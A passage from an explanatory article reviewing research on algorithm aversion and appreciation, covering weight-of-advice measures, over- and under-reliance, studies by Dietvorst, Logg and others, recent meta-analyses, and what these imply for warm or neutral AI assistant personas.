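# Algorithm aversion, algorithm appreciation and the design of AI personas

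## What does it mean to rely on advice, and how is it measured?

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give less weight to advice from an algorithm than to equally good or worse advice from a person. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when people believe it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experiments have found both tendencies, and many of the best-known experiments used simple statistical formulas that output a single number.

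AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have something those formulas lacked: a persona, meaning a consistent character and manner. The manner may be warm (friendly, caring, quick to praise) or neutral (factual and task-oriented). If people follow chatbots too readily, one possible remedy is to remove the warmth. A neutral assistant might prompt people to check its advice more, or it might seem objective and persuade them just as well. Finding out requires two quite different measurements, one of how much people rely on advice and one of when they rely on it too much.

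### The judge-adviser experiment

Much of the research on advice uses a design that psychologists call the judge-adviser system. A person (the "judge") answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer, and then answers again. The researcher compares the judge's two answers to see what the advice changed.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, showed 202 people a photograph and asked them to guess the weight of the person in it. Everyone then read the same advice, 163 pounds, and guessed again, with a chance at a $10 bonus for an accurate final guess. The standard way to score such a trial is the weight of advice:

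weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first guesses 143 pounds, reads the advice of 163, and settles on 149. She has moved 6 of the 20 pounds between her first guess and the advice, so her weight of advice is 30%. Staying at 143 would score 0%, adopting 163 would score 100%, and a final guess of 168 would score 125%. Logg and colleagues cap values above 100% at 100% and score a move away from the advice as 0%. The measure is undefined if the first guess equals the advice, and small moves change it a lot when the two are close. For example, a person who starts at 161 and moves one pound toward the advice scores 50%.

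Our imaginary participant is fairly typical. According to Logg and colleagues, people usually move 30–35% of the way towards the advice, although a judge advised by one randomly chosen peer should generally go halfway, because independent errors partly cancel. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, putting weight w on the advice multiplies the judge's average squared error by (1 − w)² + w². That comes to 1 for someone who ignores the advice, 0.58 at a weight of 30%, and 0.5 at a weight of 50%, so the usual underweighting makes the error only somewhat larger than it would be at halfway. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, also found that people weight their own opinion above the adviser's. A person who ignores an algorithm may therefore ignore all advisers, and only a comparison with a human adviser can separate distrust of machines from attachment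 to one's own view.

Different responses to advice can produce the same average weight. An average of 30% could come from ten people who each move 30% of the way towards the advice, or from three who adopt it outright and seven who ignore it. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed data from several advice studies, including that of Logg and colleagues, and found that the scores fell into three clusters, from people who declined the advice, adopted it or compromised.

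The larger limitation is that the formula doesn't take the correct answer into account. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect. Nearly everyone who moved towards it became more accurate, and nobody could meaningfully have followed it too much. If the advice had been 203 pounds and a participant had moved from 163 to 175, her weight of advice would again be 30%, but she would have moved away from a nearly correct answer. The formula can reveal over-reliance only if the adviser is sometimes wrong and the researcher scores those trials separately.

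### When following is a mistake

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. A customer who distrusts a bank adviser may still follow the advice because it seems the best option available. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

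Suppose an adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Rejecting its advice means giving the opposite answer. One person always follows the adviser, and another never does. A third looks up 30 of the answers and accepts the other 70 without checking. She catches all six of the adviser's ten errors that fall among her 30, but she also rejects two correct answers because she misreads a source each time.

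| Person | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice (over-reliance) | Rejects right advice (under-reliance) | Rejects wrong advice | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Never follows | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Checks 30 answers | 88 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 94 |

If an experiment measured only over-reliance, the person who never follows the advice would score best despite giving 90 wrong answers. Counting only how often people followed the advice would show little difference between the person who checks it (92 times) and the person who always follows it (100 times), though only the person who checks does better than the adviser.

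Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the general arithmetic for tasks of this kind. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad might, out of general wariness, reject 20 of the 100 answers at random. On average, 18 of those answers would be right and 2 wrong. Over-reliance would fall from 10 cases to 8, under-reliance would rise from 0 to 18, and her score would drop from 90 to 74. Even with perfect judgement, she could not outscore the adviser if she rejected 20 answers. The adviser made only ten errors, so at least ten of the rejected answers would be right, and her best possible score would be 90. With an adviser that is right 70% of the time, a person has much more room to reject advice, and can outscore the adviser while following just over 40% of it.

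A persona that made users warier of all its advice would reduce over-reliance, but it could still leave them worse off because they would also reject more correct answers. This loss would be greater with a more accurate assistant. A persona that made users more likely to reject wrong answers in particular would help.

Interventions can also seem to improve judgement more than they do. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from the trials on which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

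The usual definition can also count a sensible policy as over-reliance. Suppose the adviser's ten errors look exactly like its ninety right answers. Schemmer and colleagues point out that the best policy is then to follow a better adviser every time, yet a person who does so is counted as over-relying in ten cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks formal statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions. It seems safest to read over-reliance as a description of an outcome, and as a criticism of the person or the design only where some clue or practical check could have exposed the error.

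Researchers also count the outcomes differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used an approach that counts it as over-reliance when a person starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer as advice, and keeps it. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, who exclude such cases because the advice only confirmed what the person already thought.

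Leaving them out produces two rates: how often people who began wrong switch to right advice, and how often people who began right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues tested this on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw the advice without explanations switched to right advice only 30% of the time and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time, so under-reliance was the bigger problem. But to get enough errors to study, the researchers had picked the reviews so that the adviser, normally 86% accurate, was right on exactly half of them, which is no better than chance.

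The errors look far rarer in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had first answered correctly. That 1.7% is not comparable to the 28% of cases in which the hotel-review participants gave way, because the 28% is a share of only those cases in which the person began right and the advice was wrong.

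### Label, manner and content

Experiments on AI advice vary different things, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

The source label is the description people are given of who or what produced the advice. Logg and colleagues varied only this label. Some participants read that 163 pounds was the output of an algorithm, and others read that it was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm only averaged those people's guesses. Participants gave the number more weight under the algorithm label. Because the number was the same in both cases, its quality cannot explain the difference.

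Manner is how the adviser speaks. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game with two AI agents that used the same phrases, except that one opened half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" Players saw the question and the opening of the reply ("I believe it's…") but not the answer, and chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. On average, the greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%, while reliance rose by 1.7%.

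The content of advice is what it asserts, including how sure the adviser claims to be. A study that varies whether the adviser says "I'm certain" or "it could be" has varied the content, even if the change sounds like one of tone, because the two phrases imply different chances of error. Flattery such as "Great question!" leaves the content unchanged, but telling a user that a bad plan is good changes it. Researchers call the latter sycophancy, which means agreeing with or validating users beyond what the facts warrant.

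In a finished product, an assistant's manner and the content of its advice tend to change together. Suppose a company replaces a warm assistant with a neutral one and its users then make fewer mistakes. The neutral manner may have made users more careful, or the neutral assistant may have given better answers to users who were no more careful than before. Only an experiment that holds the content fixed can separate these explanations, but such an experiment cannot show what happens when the content changes too.

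### Trust, preference and decisions

People's ratings of an adviser do not always match how they use its advice. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations raised the rate at which people switched to right advice from 30% to 39%, but average trust in the AI, on a seven-point scale, was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them. A researcher who had collected only the trust ratings would have concluded that explanations did nothing. Schoeffer and colleagues describe trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. Ratings still provide some evidence about decisions, though it is weak. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations, so the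 ratings accounted for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in behaviour.

Preference is also different from reliance. On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, visitors talk to two anonymous systems side by side and vote for the one they consider better. *The silicon service spectrum* (2024) used such votes to map preferences among 17 chatbots. Visitors have nothing at stake when they vote, and nobody has to act on the winning answer. Some laboratory experiments let participants choose whose forecast will determine their bonus, which is much closer to a real decision. Even so, Logg and colleagues argue that choosing an adviser and revising one's own estimate involve somewhat different psychology, since people can endorse an adviser and still stick to their own intuition.

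Decisions are the outcome that matters most for over-reliance, and they are hardest to measure in conversation, where people now get most of their AI advice. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and that asking for one may anchor people to it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that an exchange with a large language model (the kind of system behind today's chatbots) often has no single moment of acceptance. A user may adopt a reply's framing but reject its recommendation, or accept two claims out of five. Questions about relationships or careers may have no correct answer to score against. Their suggested remedies include planting known errors in replies, recording whether users click on sources, and following up days or weeks later to see how things turned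 out. Measuring whether people check answers seems especially useful for studying personas, because someone who accepts ten correct answers without checking any will appear to rely on the AI appropriately until it gives a wrong one.

### Warmth and competence

Psychologists have a standard account of how people judge each other, which researchers have also applied to machines. Fiske and colleagues (2006), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, hold that people everywhere judge others on warmth and competence. Warmth is perceived intent, which includes friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity and trustworthiness. Competence is the perceived ability to act on that intent, which includes intelligence and skill.

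McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) ran nine studies with 3,300 participants for *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*. They found that warmth and competence are both prominent in people's impressions of AI systems, from virtual assistants to game-playing programs. People saw a system as warmer when its goals matched human interests, and as more competent when it operated without human direction. The votes in *The silicon service spectrum* fell along the same two dimensions for chatbots.

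Warmth in this sense means perceived good intent, which is different from a warm manner. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) gave people ten tokens and let them send any number to another player, who would receive triple the amount and could return some of it. When a short description presented an AI player as a "partner" who "wants what's best for you", people sent 6.3 tokens on average. When it presented the AI as an "opponent" who wants what is best for itself, they sent 3.5. No player said anything friendly or unfriendly. The description worked as a source label and changed the AI's perceived intent. A plain-spoken assistant could therefore count as warm if its users believe it is on their side, and removing the pleasantries might not change that belief.

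Perceived warmth and competence are not independent. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), researchers varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately. Raising its competence from the lowest level to the middle one also raised its perceived warmth by 1.1 points, while raising its warmth from the lowest level to the highest raised perceived warmth by 2.8. In the trivia study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent with the greetings seemed both warmer and slightly more competent to players. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues note that when people judge other people, one dimension tends to fall as the other rises, so a kind person may seem less able. If that held for chatbots, a neutral assistant would seem less warm but more competent.

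## Which experiments found that people avoid algorithms, and which that they prefer them?

Researchers compared human and machine advice long before machines had personas. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies of health and behaviour in which statistical formulas beat human forecasters by 10% on average. Someone who wants an accurate forecast and knows nothing else about either should therefore usually pick the formula.

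Early evidence on whether people avoid algorithms was mixed. Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that people forecasting share prices gave more weight to advice from human experts than from statistical methods. But Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) found that, on logic problems, people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system", a program that applies rules drawn from specialists, than when they thought it came from a human. Dijkstra (1999) found that this preference persisted after people saw the system make mistakes.

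Logg and colleagues, who review this earlier work, argue that when a study compares an algorithm with a human expert such as a doctor, it is unclear how much weight the single expert deserves. People who follow the doctor more often than the algorithm may therefore not be making a mistake. The same doubt applies to the share-price result.

### Watching a model make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people forgive a person's errors more readily than a machine's. In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers. They read real past students' test scores, essay quality, work experience and other details, then predicted each student's percentile in the class on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect and career success. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

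Some participants first practiced on 15 cases, in which they saw the model's predictions, made their own, or did both, and learned the right answer after each case. Others had no practice. Everyone then made a single choice to be paid for either the model's predictions or their own on the next ten students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The researchers also ran this design online with a different task, predicting a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, in number of departing airline passengers. The practice stage had ten cases, and the choice applied to a single forecast worth up to $1. The table shows the share of people who bet on the model.

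| What people saw before choosing | Admissions task (361 people) | Airline task (1,036 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

The counts behind these percentages come from two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* for admissions and *Reproducing the original findings* for airlines. In both tasks, most people bet on the model if they had not seen it make forecasts, but on themselves if they had. Seeing their own errors did not make people similarly reluctant to rely on their own forecasts. Across all five studies, the 741 people who saw both forecasters in practice were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

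Avoiding the model cost participants money. In the admissions task, the model's predictions would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. Watching the model lowered the share who bet on it by 40 percentage points, so watching cost each person about 16 cents on average (40% of the 40-cent difference). In the airline task, the model would have earned 49 cents and the participants 30 cents.

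The admissions model was not very accurate, though. In practice its predictions missed by about 23 percentiles on average, while guessing 50 for every student would miss by 25 if the true percentiles were spread evenly from 0 to 100. The participants missed by about 27, so the model was still the better choice, but they saw forecasts that were usually far off. The airline task is a fairer test because the model's average error there (4.4 ranks in practice) was about half the participants' (8.3). Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it, but by 15 percentage points instead of 40. The two tasks also differed in other ways, including pay and participants, so the model's greater accuracy may not be the reason for the smaller effect.

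Dietvorst and colleagues have at least repeated their airline result. They first ran the study with 410 people, then again with the 1,036 in the table, because some similar studies they had done earlier gave weaker results. *Selecting a study for replication* mentions a further replication and extension by Jung and Seiter (2021).

Losing confidence in the model may not have been a mistake. In the larger airline study, people without practice expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. People who had watched it expected about 15, which was still too high but much closer. Choosing the human forecast over the model's is harder to defend, because the same people expected to rank only about 9 states exactly right themselves. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. They seemed to want the model to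 be clearly better before they would rely on it.

People's confidence in their own judgement explains part of this. In another study, 206 people saw both forecasters in the admissions task and were then paid under different rules. Those paid for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the actual result, an easier target than the other rules set, were the least likely to choose the model. They were more confident in their own forecasts than people under the stricter rules (3.20 against 2.67 on a five-point scale), but about equally confident in the model.

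A preference for one's own forecasts cannot fully explain the aversion, however. Dietvorst and colleagues also had 354 new people choose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first study, after seeing what that stranger had seen. As in the first study, watching the model made people less likely to bet on it, even though their own forecasts were no longer an option. Overall, they bet on the model more often than people in the first study had, which suggests that people are more reluctant to choose an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment.

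### Letting people adjust the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for a way to get people to use a model they knew to be imperfect. They asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% used them. This rose to 76% when people could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions.

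Letting people adjust the model's predictions slightly was enough to make more of them use it. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% used the model when they could not change its predictions. The share rose to 71% when they could change them by up to 10 percentiles, and to 68% when they could change them by up to 2. People with the 2-percentile limit changed the predictions by 1.3 percentiles on average.

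Forecasts also became more accurate. The gain came from people who would otherwise have ignored the model and made large errors of their own. The adjustments themselves were probably not the reason, since Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's changes to an algorithm's forecasts often made them worse. In a third study, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more willing to use an algorithm for later forecasts.

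*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) describes handing a decision to an algorithm as giving up control in return for better outcomes. That fits these results well. If two percentiles of leeway can win over a fifth of the participants, many of those who refused the fixed model cannot have thought its predictions worthless, and may have objected instead to having no say in them.

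### The same number under two labels

Logg and colleagues instead tested whether people give advice more or less weight when they think an algorithm produced it. The photograph experiment was the first of several in which they varied only the source label. The table gives the average weight of advice in each.

| Task | People | "Algorithm" label | Human label | Human source named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
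| Body weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% | Average of earlier participants |
| Next week's chart position of ten songs | 215 | 37% | 21% | 275 other participants |
| How attractive one person would find another | 286 | 38% | 26% | 48 other people |
| Body weight again | 102 | 50% | 35% | One other participant |

The researchers chose these tasks to range from objective to subjective. For the songs, people saw a graph of each song's past positions on the Billboard Hot 100 and predicted the next one. For attraction, they read a description of a man or a woman, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how the person described would rate the date's looks, humour and company. Logg and colleagues call this the most subjective domain they could think of, and people still gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm.

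Logg and colleagues showed the attraction study to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgement, and asked them to predict its results, with a chance to win $100 for accuracy. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than algorithmic advice. People had given the algorithm's advice about 11 points more. Senior academics predicted no better than graduate students.

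The preference for algorithms might appear only when people consider one adviser at a time. The second body-weight experiment tested this by letting 52 more people choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant. Three-quarters of them (39) chose the algorithm.

Another possibility is that the labels gave people a good reason to prefer the algorithm. "Another participant" means one stranger's guess, whereas people may assume that an algorithm draws on a lot of data. That could explain the result in the table's last row, but it is less convincing for the songs and the attraction ratings, where people were told that the human advice came from a crowd of 275 or 48 and were given no similar assurance about the algorithm.

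People can also prefer an algorithm's advice and still use it too little. In a last experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that the human advice came from one person picked at random out of 314, and that the algorithm's advice was based on the estimates of all 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 24% and the algorithm's 34%. According to the researchers, the person's advice deserved 50%, and the algorithm's deserved 100% because it pooled so many independent estimates. Participants therefore showed algorithm appreciation, but they fell 66 points short of the ideal weight for the algorithm and 26 points short for the person.

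### Professionals and the public

Most of these participants were members of the public or students. Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 national-security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors, and compared them with 301 people online. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and the probability of three events, including Britain formally beginning its exit from the European Union before July 2017.

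The public again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice of either kind, less than the 30% usual in such studies. This is not algorithm aversion, since they also discounted human advice, but it was costly all the same. When the advice came with the algorithm label, the public's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'. (The groups differed in more than experience: 67 of the 70 professionals were men.)

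One of the three forecasts came with poor advice, which is rare in these experiments. The advice gave a 12% chance that a government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December. Anyone who lowered their estimate towards 12% became less accurate. Logg and colleagues report accuracy only for the three forecasts combined, so we can't tell from their results whether the public's readiness to follow advice made them less accurate on this one. Everywhere else in their paper, giving the algorithm more weight either improved accuracy or did no harm.

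*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a more recent comparison, found no such gap between professionals and the public. People failed to follow correct advice from an algorithm in 45.1% of cases in a sample of the US public, and in 44.4% at West Point, the US Military Academy. The study classes all such cases as algorithm aversion, but under-reliance is a better name because, as the study acknowledges, people may keep a first answer out of confidence in it, whatever they think of the system.

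### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Logg and colleagues' participants never saw how accurate the algorithm had been. When Dietvorst and colleagues also withheld this information, their participants did not avoid the model. In the admissions task, 65% of people with no practice chose it over their own judgment. Logg and colleagues point this out, and complain that later authors have cited the 2015 studies as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms. Those studies found, more narrowly, that people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it err.

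People's willingness to choose an algorithm also depends on whose estimate is the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without the practice and had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale), but people rated their own estimates above a stranger's (2.86 against 2.53), so the drop seems to come from a higher opinion of oneself. Given the same choice on the same task, only 54% of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had chosen the model, so the share who choose the algorithm varies between samples even when little else does.

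The result can also depend on how participants are allowed to respond. Suppose someone gives 45% weight to a number from an algorithm and 30% to the same number from a person. She shows algorithm appreciation. If she must instead choose between the algorithm's number and her own, she may well keep her own, since she trusts it slightly more. An experimenter who offers only that choice will count her as rejecting algorithms, even though her attitude has not changed.

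The effect of seen errors is the least settled of these differences. Dijkstra's participants still preferred the expert system after it had erred. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, by Filiz, Judek and colleagues, people predicted over 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall, and could get help from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. They learned the outcome after each round, so they often saw the algorithm fail, yet their aversion to it fell. They also became better at judging their own forecasting ability. Ten or fifteen practice cases may be enough to show people that a model makes mistakes, but too few to teach them that their own forecasts are worse than the model's.

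What people regard as normal may also affect how they judge errors. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described a college that tested its admissions process and found that it had missed 16 of 30 students who would fail to graduate. In one version an algorithm made the errors, and in another a human officer did. When the scenario presented human officers as the established method, participants rated the algorithm's errors at 5.01 for seriousness and concern, on a six-point scale, and the officer's identical errors at 4.23. When it presented algorithms as the established method, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. Participants were judging a story, with no money at stake, but the results suggest that some of the harshness in the 2015 studies was a reaction to novelty and could fade as algorithms become ordinary.

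Neither Logg and colleagues nor Dietvorst and colleagues tested how much weight people give to estimates from a human and an algorithm after seeing both make the same errors. That test would connect their findings most directly. Their experiments do support the prediction that, when seeking advice on unfamiliar questions, people will tend to listen to an algorithm at least as much as to another layperson until they see it make a mistake. Logg and colleagues note that people often have to act long before they can learn whether a forecast was right, and sometimes never find out.

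### Getting people to use algorithms more

Since 2015 many researchers have treated algorithm aversion as a problem to solve. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experimental studies of ways to reduce it. The average effect was 0.23. If that figure is in standard deviations, as such figures usually are, the typical person who received an intervention was more accepting of the algorithm than about 59% of those who did not. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had the largest effect, 0.55, which raises that share to about 71%. Capogrosso and colleagues suggest that future research could test promising approaches such as telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or framing the task as more objective.

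These numbers measure acceptance, and greater acceptance improves decisions only if the algorithm forecasts better than the people using it. In the admissions task, an intervention that brought the share of people betting on the model from 24% back to 64% would have raised average earnings by about 16 cents. If the participants had been better forecasters than the model by the same margin, it would have lowered earnings by the same amount. Telling people that thousands of others found a tool useful could increase their use of it in either case, because the message doesn't help them recognise a bad forecast.

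Letting people adjust the output is more promising in this respect, since they can correct errors they notice. But Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were just as willing to use the model when they could move its predictions by only 2 percentiles as when they could move them further, and 2 percentiles is far too little to fix a forecast that misses by 17.5 on average. The small limit did no harm there because the model beat most of its users, but with a worse model it could make people comfortable with errors they could barely correct.

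## What decides whether people follow the algorithm or the person?

In most of the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues and Logg and colleagues, people estimated a number, such as a student's percentile or a man's weight. People also encounter algorithms in clinics, job applications and dating apps, where they may not care most about a good forecasting record. Researchers have run hundreds of comparisons between AI and human judgement in such settings, and in 2025 three teams pooled many of them to find out what leads people to prefer the machine or the person.

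### Capability and personal treatment

In *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues propose that the choice depends on whether people believe AI is better than humans at the task and whether they believe the task calls for treatment suited to the individual. Their Capability–Personalization Framework predicts appreciation only when people think the AI is more capable and personal treatment is unnecessary, and aversion in every other case. Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people want to see themselves as distinct from others and tend to think AI works by rote, however much data it has learned from.

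Qin and colleagues tested this on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies covered 93 decision contexts. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each context for how capable AI seemed and how much the task needed a personal approach. The effect size is Cohen's d, the average response to the AI minus the average response to the human, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of responses). A positive value means people responded more favourably to the AI on average.

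Qin and colleagues found a d of 0.27 where both conditions held (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) and −0.50 everywhere else (−0.63 to −0.37). If responses follow a bell curve, the typical response to the AI was more favourable than 61% of responses to the human where both conditions held, but only 31% elsewhere.

The table sorts four everyday tasks by the framework. The last column gives the average d that Qin and colleagues report for each kind of context after removing eight outliers.

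| Task | Is AI thought more capable? | Is personal treatment thought necessary? | Prediction | Average d for such contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fraudulent card payments | Yes | No | Appreciation | 0.27 |
| Checking a mole for skin cancer | Yes | Yes | Aversion | −0.43 |
| Giving therapy | No | Yes | Aversion | −0.36 |
| Judging a cake competition | No | No | Aversion | −0.47 |

The yes and no answers are guesses at what most people believe, and the cake competition is invented. Someone who thinks AI is no better than a doctor at checking moles would put that task in the same row as therapy.

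The effect of one belief seems to depend on the other. A need for personal treatment lowers the average by 0.70 when people think the AI is more capable, but makes little difference when they don't, and the average is then about as negative for cakes as for therapy. So persuading people that an AI therapist is skilled should not be enough to win them over if they still want to be treated as individuals.

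Capability also seems to depend on more than how logical the task is. Thirteen coders rated the same contexts for logical reasoning and emotion. When Qin and colleagues used the logic ratings in place of the capability ratings, the contexts that should have favoured AI came out at −0.20. People apparently have to believe that AI does the job better before they favour it, and they don't believe this of every job that involves reasoning.

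Some caution about the framework is warranted because the ratings came from coders rather than from participants in the original experiments, and contexts that differ in perceived capability probably differ in other ways too. The results also vary widely within each row of the table. Based on the spread that Qin and colleagues report, roughly one in five studies of tasks like fraud detection would still find some aversion.

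Appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, for attitudes than for behaviour, when each participant judged only one adviser, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. Lu suggests that people who worry about losing their jobs to AI are less likely to embrace it. This is plausible, but a comparison between countries can't show that it explains the unemployment result. The result for internet use doesn't fit well with the idea that people warm to AI as they get used to technology.

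### Why the averages differ

Two teams of marketing researchers reached milder overall results in 2025. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela studied consumers' responses to AI in *Not all AI is created equal*, and Li, Lai and Wang studied acceptance of AI as a substitute for a human in *From Tools to Agents*.

| Meta-analysis | Effect sizes | Participants | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 442 | 82,078 | 0.27 if both conditions hold, otherwise −0.50 |
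| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 | 76,142 | −0.21 |
| Li and colleagues | 287 | 119,358 | −0.15 |

These numbers are closer than they look, because an overall average depends on which tasks researchers studied. If Qin and colleagues' two figures held everywhere, a collection in which 38% of the effects came from tasks like fraud detection would average −0.21, and one with 45% would average −0.15, so neither average measures a fixed human attitude to machines. The effects in Zehnle and colleagues' data also vary widely, and if they follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour the AI.

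The outcome that researchers measure also matters. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.31 for people's feelings about AI, −0.22 for behavioural responses and −0.11 for judgements such as how competent it is. Studies of how comfortable patients feel will therefore tend to report more aversion than studies of whether patients think the diagnosis is likely to be right. Li and colleagues, who combined attitudes and behaviour into a single measure of acceptance, found similar averages for the two (−0.12 and −0.17). But after they adjusted for other differences between studies, acceptance was 0.27 lower when researchers measured behaviour rather than attitudes.

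The teams disagree outright about which types of AI people respond to better. Zehnle and colleagues found much stronger aversion to robots (−0.83) than to algorithms (−0.24) or AI assistants (−0.22), whereas Qin and colleagues found that robots did better than algorithms. The −0.83 figure rests on only 13 effects, so a few unpopular robots could account for it.

The findings agree more closely on how an AI's degree of control affects acceptance. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for AI with limited autonomy. Li and colleagues likewise found that people accept AI less when it carries out decisions than when it only advises. They also found that people accept general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT more than specialised ones. An assistant that answers questions and leaves the decision to the user should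 therefore meet less resistance than the overall averages suggest.

Aversion is also weaker in more recent studies. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average was −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards. In the later period, judgements of competence and performance reached 0.02, but feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) stayed negative. Li and colleagues estimate that acceptance rises by 0.02 a year. At that rate, their average reluctance of 0.15 would disappear within eight years.

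Most of the evidence is too old for people's experience with chatbots to explain this trend. Zehnle and colleagues' studies run from 2002 to 2023, and the latest articles in Qin and colleagues' collection date from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they study.

### Objective and subjective tasks

In the best-known experiments on task type, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. Their evidence came from four online experiments with over 1,400 people and two field studies with over 56,000. Castelo and colleagues argue that people think machines share our logic but not our emotion and intuition, so they expect algorithms to do badly at tasks that humans approach by feel.

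Castelo and colleagues also found that people's view of a task can change, and that they rely on algorithms more when a task seems more objective. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes a test with Facebook advertisements for algorithmic dating advice. One advertisement only mentioned the advice. People were more likely to click on the other, which added that, according to studies, objective and quantifiable data are the best way to choose whom to date. This is useful evidence from outside the laboratory, but the second advertisement also made a stronger claim for the product, which might have raised clicks for a human matchmaker too. The test also measured only clicks, so it doesn't show whether people would follow the advice.

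Other results fit less well. Logg and colleagues' participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person, even when predicting whom a stranger would find attractive. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants showed no systematic preference for the human answers. Zehnle and colleagues report an average of −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

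My reading of Castelo and colleagues' own explanation would reconcile most of this.

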